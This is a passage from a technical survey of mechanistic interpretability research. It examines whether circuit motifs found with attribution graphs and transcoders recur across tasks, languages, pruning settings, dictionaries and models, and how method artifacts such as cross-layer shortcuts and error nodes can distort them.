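Reuse of a feature is weaker evidence than reuse of a motif, because the same feature can play different roles. The features for "4 + 5", for example, can promote an answer or supply an intermediate result, depending partly on other features that recognise the type of expression. A list of shared features would contain one entry for both uses, but a catalogue of motifs should probably list them separately.

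Circuits shared between languages are the other main example. On prompts asking for the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues could separately change the operation, the word it applies to and the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. They also took a varied set of paragraphs and their translations and measured what fraction of the features active on either version were active on both. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages that don't share an alphabet.

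This counts as one mechanism serving several tasks only if translating a question creates a new task. The three prompts are the same question in different languages, so a shared circuit is less surprising here than one shared by citations and astronomical tables. Still, it shows that the model's categories need not follow the wording of the prompts.

Franco and colleagues found less sharing when they traced the name task in mGPT, a multilingual model, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused the same components in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for distance in syntax and 0.88 for distance in ancestry. These correlations rest on only six pairs of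 languages, though Gemma 2 2B gave similar values.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They used different models and tasks, and a feature for "opposite" is a different kind of unit from a signal that directs one attention head. In mGPT, comparing components suggests that four languages share one mechanism, while comparing signals suggests that each language has a partly separate version.

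### Groups that never mixed tasks

Rai and colleagues also tried to find mechanisms without using task labels. For each prompt, they recorded which connections accounted for 99% of the total attribution. They compressed these records to 20 numbers per prompt and clustered the prompts with a standard algorithm. In GPT-2 Small, a mixture of the name and sequence tasks produced seven clusters, four with only name prompts and three with only sequence prompts. In the other two mixtures, from the larger models, each cluster also contained prompts from only one task.

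If the two tasks are equally common, this result corresponds to the full 1 bit of mutual information, with several mechanisms per task and none shared between them. The circuits of random groups worked on both tasks, while those of the sequence clusters had a faithfulness near zero on almost all name prompts.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that mechanisms cross tasks, but several choices in the method favour finding separate mechanisms. The units are whole attention heads, whole MLP layers and the connections between them, so the records show which parts mattered but not what they computed. If a model used different heads to carry out the same steps for two tasks, the algorithm would treat this as two different mechanisms.

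The algorithm also assigns each prompt to one cluster by its whole pattern, although a prompt can involve several motifs. In the experiments with mixed datasets, between 24% and 44% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to both single-task circuits, but the two tasks' prompts still fell into different clusters because the remaining connections differed. The algorithm would be even more likely to miss an addition step inside a citation.

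The clusters may also partly reflect format, because prompts for the same task have similar lengths, vocabulary and punctuation. Within the name task, clusters tended to separate prompts with two people, prompts with three, and prompts that use letters instead of names. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, the algorithm reliably put the two variants in different clusters. For the other pairs, its clusters were not consistently more informative than a random split.

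The result therefore supports only the conclusion that, across these four tasks, the overall pattern of which components matter depends on the task. Smaller patterns, which are what a catalogue of motifs usually lists, could still recur across tasks.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

The effect of the unit is easier to see in an experiment that varies it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the circuit Cᵢ is the most influential 10% of units. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Consistency within a task is

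reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over the examples,

which is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits from the model and calculated

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit).

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The table gives results for two ways of scoring influence.

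| Units | Median reuse within a task | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

With large units, examples look alike both within a task and across tasks. With neurons, the tasks are clearly distinct, but two examples of one task share few units. An analyst could therefore find support for either part of the claim by choosing the unit, since a model seems to solve one task in many ways when the units are neurons and to use one mechanism for every task when they are whole MLP blocks.

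Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in only one model, Gemma 2 2B, where the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Transcoder features might do better, but this result is a reason not to match motifs by the identity of their features. The alternative is to match them by role and by response to interventions, as in the looser criteria for deciding when two subgraphs are the same.

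The lack of specificity is compatible with the results of Rai and colleagues, whose circuits also consisted of heads and MLPs but worked poorly on other tasks. The experiments differed: Li and Subramani removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, while Rai and colleagues kept the circuit's connections and disabled the rest. Removing an MLP block that every task needs hurts performance on all of them, but keeping that block is not enough to perform any of them. Tasks can therefore depend on many of the same components and still differ in how those components are connected and in what else they need.

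In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to all six task circuits. One head attends mostly to the start-of-text token, where attention often goes when no other token is useful. The other two attend to the relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that such overlap could mean that models build reusable motifs, which might help them generalise.

Those two heads are reasonable candidates for a shared mechanism, but the MLP blocks are not, since each contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things. The same objection applies to earlier work that they cite. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the name task and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads, which researchers took as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani find heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so the 78% figure needs to be compared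 with the overlap between unrelated tasks. Overlap also depends on the scoring method. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56, while circuits that this method and another found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23.

Addition was again an exception. Removing only the components that addition did not share with a second task reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%. For the other tasks, removing such components reduced accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

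### Concept probes and the problem of format

Circuits can also vary from prompt to prompt while sharing a common core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced attribution graphs in Gemma 2 2B to a probe's score instead of an output token. Each probe detects one concept in the model's activations, either toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. The resulting graph shows which features make that concept detectable on a given prompt, even if the model writes nothing about it.

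These graphs differ from the next-token graphs for the same prompts. When the researchers removed features that appeared only in the toxicity graph, the toxicity score fell from 103 to 41 and the next token never changed. When they removed features that appeared only in the next-token graph, the token always changed and the score stayed at 102. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed the token in 25% of cases. Two graphs for one prompt can therefore reflect different mechanisms, so a table of motifs against tasks has to record what each graph explains as well as the prompt's task.

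Across 100 prompts for each concept, most of the graph varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers call these features a shared core. However, a random feature is a weak baseline because most features are inactive on most text. It is also unclear how much of the core represents the concept.

The most informative sentiment feature appears in 87 of 100 cases but is almost equally active on positive and negative examples. It seems to detect the kind of text, here film reviews. Another feature appears in the graphs of 71 prompts that require reasoning and of none that require only recall. If there were 100 prompts of each kind, this would give about 0.5 bits of mutual information, a high value for a single feature. But it responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it probably detects questions that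 offer two alternatives, which are common in the reasoning dataset. The few features that the concepts share have a similar explanation. Several mark a neutral or factual tone, which is evidence against toxicity and for reasoning or truthfulness.

Format can therefore make a motif seem tied to a task or make unrelated tasks seem to share one. To separate these effects, analysts can vary format and computation independently. For addition, they could collect citations and financial tables, and in each format choose some prompts where the model must add to get the next number and others where it can copy the number from earlier in the text. Suppose they trace 25 graphs for each of the four kinds of prompt and, in both formats, find the addition motif in 20 of the 25 when a sum is necessary and in 2 of the 25 otherwise. The motif would then have 0.43 bits of mutual information with the need to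 add and none with the format. If the motif instead appeared mostly in one format, whether or not a sum was necessary, it would be a detector of citations or tables. None of the studies discussed here includes this kind of test on attribution graphs from several tasks.

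## Checking that a motif belongs to the model and not to the method

The prompt format or the tool that traces the graphs can make a motif look real when it isn't. To test for this, an analyst can change one of them at a time and see whether the motif is still there.

| Change | If the motif disappears | What the check can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary (the set of learned features) | It may come from how researchers trained the features | Errors that all the dictionaries share |
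| The pruning threshold | At least one of its steps is weak | A strong artifact |
| The prompts used for extraction | It may belong to those prompts, or to noise in the search | Anything both sets of prompts have in common |
| The model | It may be peculiar to one model, or the second model's dictionary may be worse | Flaws in the method used on both models |

### Changing the dictionary

The smallest change to the method is to retrain the same transcoder from a different random start. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tried this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It counted a feature as stable if the second dictionary had a feature whose read and write directions both matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, and most of the stable features matched single neurons. Stable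 features are active more often than their number suggests, so they should make up a larger share of a graph than of the dictionary. Still, a motif defined by particular features is unlikely to survive retraining.

A larger change is to replace a cross-layer transcoder with a per-layer one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that cross-layer transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps. The team describes the experiments in a forum post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*.

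One test used a tiny network built by hand, so its mechanism was known exactly. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks that both are true. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The cross-layer transcoder's one-step account is wrong, because cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network.

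The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Activating another feature increases the penalty a lot, but having an active feature write to more layers increases it only a little. If a feature writes with equal strength to nine layers, its combined decoder vector is only three times as long as it would be for one layer, because the length grows with the square root of the number of layers. The team suggests penalising each layer's vector separately, which would make the penalty for nine layers nine times as large as for one. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

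Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a cross-layer transcoder had nearly all of its direct contribution to the output coming from the first two layers, while a per-layer transcoder had it spread fairly evenly over the layers.

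The two tools can also suggest different explanations of the same prompt. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds some memorised detail. The cross-layer graph has no similar group of verb features, which suggests pure memorisation.

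The team then tested the verb features on other text. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Pushing them in the opposite direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results are good evidence that the model has such a mechanism, but they don't show how much the mechanism contributes to the memorised licence. The team accepts that the cross-layer account could be right in this case.

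Cross-layer transcoders tend to remove intermediate steps, so the Texas step in Haiku's graph for Dallas is unlikely to be an artifact of the method. However, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin could appear larger in the graph than it is in the model. Analysts should measure it again with per-layer features or neurons before reporting its size.

### One behaviour in different units

GPT-2 Small's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" is a useful test case because researchers have explained it using several kinds of unit. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, which looks like a general comparison of numbers.

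Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The researchers traced the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten likeliest outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and measured what each feature adds to the logit of each possible ending t:

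contribution = Σᵢ a · W_dec(i) · u(t),

where a is the feature's activation, W_dec(i) is what it writes to layer i, and u(t) is the direction the model uses to score t. The table describes five of the features they picked out.

| Starting years on which the feature has an effect | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Large numbers, especially above 60, so it can promote 62 even after 90 |
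| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Numbers around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, while it suppresses larger ones |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

In terms of these features, the behaviour looks like a general preference for large numbers combined with many narrow rules. The fourth feature works against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. The feature for odd years is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general. A catalogue might list this behaviour as a comparison if it were based on neurons, but as a lookup table if it were based on these features.

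The choice of prompt explains part of the difference, because features that are active only near 11 were bound to be selected.

Under either account, switching off a narrow feature will cause mistakes only for the minority of starting years that activate it, so this test can't show which account is right. Removing a neuron is more informative because neurons are parts of the original model. If removing one causes mistakes for starting years throughout the century, those years share machinery that the transcoder has divided up.

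*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studied the same behaviour with a third method, per-layer transcoders, and separated the part of a circuit that depends on the input from the part that doesn't. If the model uses a general comparison, it should appear largely in the input-independent part.

### Changing the pruning threshold

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same full graph at several settings, using short prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows one run with three settings. Each setting specifies how much cumulative influence to keep when selecting nodes and edges.

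| Kept for nodes / edges | Edges left | Influence on the output retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 95% | 625 | 78% |
| 80% / 98% | 6,917 | 88% |
| 90% / 99% | 25,478 | 93% |

Only 625 edges, or 2.5%, appear in the graphs from all three pruning settings, and the average Jaccard similarity between the graphs is 0.13. These 625 edges, which Parekh calls the consensus, make up the entire smallest graph, and 0.13 is exactly the average expected when each larger graph contains the smaller ones. Agreement between the three settings therefore adds no evidence beyond what the tightest pruning already shows.

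Parekh found 6,214 edges outside the consensus that appear in only one or two of the graphs but together carry 45% of the influence. A motif that depends on these edges could be real, even though each edge is weak. For each motif, a catalogue could report the strictest setting at which all its steps still appear.

Parekh also tested the consensus in the original models. He set a random half of the internal states to zero, then restored some of them. Restoring states at the layers and positions in the consensus recovered more of the correct output than restoring matched states on 17 of 20 prompts. When he replaced the states with those from another prompt instead of zeroing them, the consensus did better on only 13 of 20, which chance could explain. Both experiments test layers and positions, so they provide little evidence about individual edges.

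### Changing the prompts used for extraction

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C, the model has to output D. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, which gave five conditions. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

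The circuits looked quite different, with an average Jaccard similarity between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and on whether the circuits came from the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions from one band. Yet a circuit tested on another draw from its band kept 99% to 102% of its original accuracy, so most of the variation did not affect performance.

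To check whether any edges were specialised, the researchers began with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges found for only one band and calculated

transfer = (average gain in accuracy on the other bands) / (gain on that band).

The result was 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the others. Edges found only with rare words therefore help with common words almost as much. When the researchers moved internal states between bands, the output followed the transplanted state in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models.

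These tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests also detected this difference.

As with the task variants of Rai and colleagues, overlap is a poor guide here, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. That test should keep only the selected connections. A looser version, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so it can make a very incomplete circuit look sufficient.

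The circuits in this study were made of attention heads and MLP blocks. It is not yet known whether circuits made of features vary in the same harmless way.

### Changing the model

Some motifs depend on the model, and planning a later word seems to be one of them. But researchers who change the model usually change the dictionary too. Lindsey and colleagues studied planning in Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen studied it in Qwen-3 with per-layer transcoders and traced only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph. Any of these differences could affect whether a plan is visible. Gemma-2-2B is a good model for measuring the effect of the dictionary alone, because both kinds of transcoder are publicly available for it.

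*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026) proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without matching their features or first describing the interpretation. Two interpretations count as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This could show that two models work alike, but an analyst would still have to identify the motif they share.

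### When addition looks like a lookup table

Agreement between dictionaries is evidence that a motif belongs to the model only if the dictionaries could have disagreed. All transcoders describe a computation with separate, rarely active features, so they can all break a continuous shape into pieces.

Haiku's graphs for addition contain features for cases such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and together these features resemble a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix. Distance along a helix can track a number's size, and the angle around it repeats, as last digits do.

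Suppose a model represents each last digit n as an angle of 36° × n. The angles for 6 and 9 are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. That is the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5, which is the last digit of 6 + 9. Adding the angles works for every pair of digits, but a transcoder that approximates the circle with ten separate features may need up to a hundred more for the pairs.

Neuron activity can hint at the shape of the underlying representation. Arora and colleagues found that one neuron group was active for sums near 42 and near 142, which suggests a representation that repeats every hundred. An analyst could also remove only the two directions that contain the suspected circle. If the model then fails on sums with every last digit, the digits share one representation, though the model might still use a table to combine them.

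### Why information moved

Attribution graphs with frozen attention show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain this.

Like Franco and colleagues, they work from a head's attention score before normalisation. They write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for bias and error. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend from one token to the other.

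The researchers also measure how much each head contributes to each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. The researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and the resulting edges may hold only for the prompt studied.

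The extension supplies what was missing from the Aunt Sally example. The important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from "Sally", but only where it affects attention, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

It also revealed a possible new motif. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to retrieve the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so this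 computation may serve quite different tasks. A graph with frozen attention would show the effects of this check but not how the heads perform it.

The method still explains the score for only one token at a time. A head's attention to that token also depends on the scores of the other tokens, and researchers have to look for that effect by hand.

### Steps hidden in error nodes

Kamath and colleagues also returned to the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Haiku attends to option B because features for a correct answer are active on 1945. The researchers could not fully work out how those features arise, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

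How much influence passes through error nodes depends on the dictionary. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared transcoders on 100 prompts. Letting the layers share a budget of 360 active features per token, instead of giving each layer a fixed part of the same budget, raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Completeness rose only from 0.894 to 0.902. Even with the better transcoder, more than a third of the influence passed through error nodes.

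Error nodes hide long chains more than short ones. If features supply 90% of the input at every step, 81% of the influence has passed only through features after two steps, but only 59% has after five. A survey will therefore tend to undercount motifs with many steps, even if the features capture each step equally well.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

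yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learns the two expected features for each input. Olah then made one particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the layer treats it like any other. One special feature is sparser than three ordinary ones, so the penalty rewards memorisation.

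This could affect the MIT licence example. The licence appears in so many software projects that a transcoder might memorise it whether or not the model does. Per-layer transcoders can have this problem too.

Small changes to the input can expose the problem. In the real layer, changing the first input affects only the first output, but with the special feature it also affects the second and third. Olah calculated these sensitivities for the layer and the transcoder, and penalised the difference during training:

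‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

where each matrix J records how every output responds to every input. The penalty removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the sensitivities.

He also distinguishes a wrong mechanism from a needlessly complicated description of the right one. Breaking a helix into many features might only be needlessly complicated, but it still matters for a catalogue, where a rotation and a lookup table would be separate entries.

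### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect dictionary would not settle whether a task has only one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name task. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for choosing the same connections again. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero.

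Chen and colleagues also found pairs of circuits with 5% to 11% similarity for eight other tasks and task variants. Across 20 searches for the name task, only 11 of the 7,382 connections used by any circuit appeared in all of them. They attribute this to the number of possible combinations. The output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, so very different subsets can add up to almost the same total.

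But the two circuits aren't simply backups for each other. Removing the first circuit takes out only 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. Either the shared connections matter a lot, or the remaining connections interfere.

The researchers also found a circuit of three connections, running from the input through one MLP and one attention head to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these connections from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The connections therefore don't work only as a chain, because then removing one would reduce accuracy as much as removing two.

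The test is lenient, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Setting the other connections to zero also puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. Other searches by Chen and colleagues show how much these choices matter. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the name task.

| Search method and condition | Connections in every circuit | Connections in any circuit | Share in every circuit |
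|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, other connections set to zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, other connections carry values from an altered prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, circuit has to choose the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, circuit has to match the model's full output | 226 | 787 | 29% |

Each method's results were much more consistent under the second condition. More realistic conditions and more demanding tests therefore rule out many of the alternatives, but far from all.

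### How far interventions and agreement narrow the field

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as a valid, causally relevant account of the task, but not the only one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues found that explanations in words aren't unique either. They listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and saw that many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match one network's internal states.

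Some common tests are especially weak. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, according to a result cited in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The survey ranks claims from the presence of a feature in the model to an explanation of its computation, and claims near the explanatory end require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

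Interventions in the original model, together with agreement between methods, are good evidence that an intermediate step such as Texas belongs to the model and not to the method. Such a step appeared in both Haiku's features and Llama's neurons, and replacing the state in Haiku changed the capital to match. Neurons don't come from transcoder training, so they wouldn't share its mistakes. A second transcoder would be a weaker check, because its training would similarly reward sparse features and memorising repeated text.

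Interventions give weaker evidence about how a step works. Swapping Texas for California changes the answer whether the model looks up capitals in a table or computes them some other way. A failed intervention can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate. In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest.

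The alternatives may also matter less for motifs than for exact circuits. In the copying study, induction heads rely on earlier heads that mark each token with the one before it. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism was in the core shared by all five conditions, while the less stable connections mostly involved other heads. Chen and colleagues compared connections rather than roles, so their low-overlap circuits could still carry out the same steps with different parts. Someone could test this by identifying the steps in two of those circuits and swapping their intermediate results.
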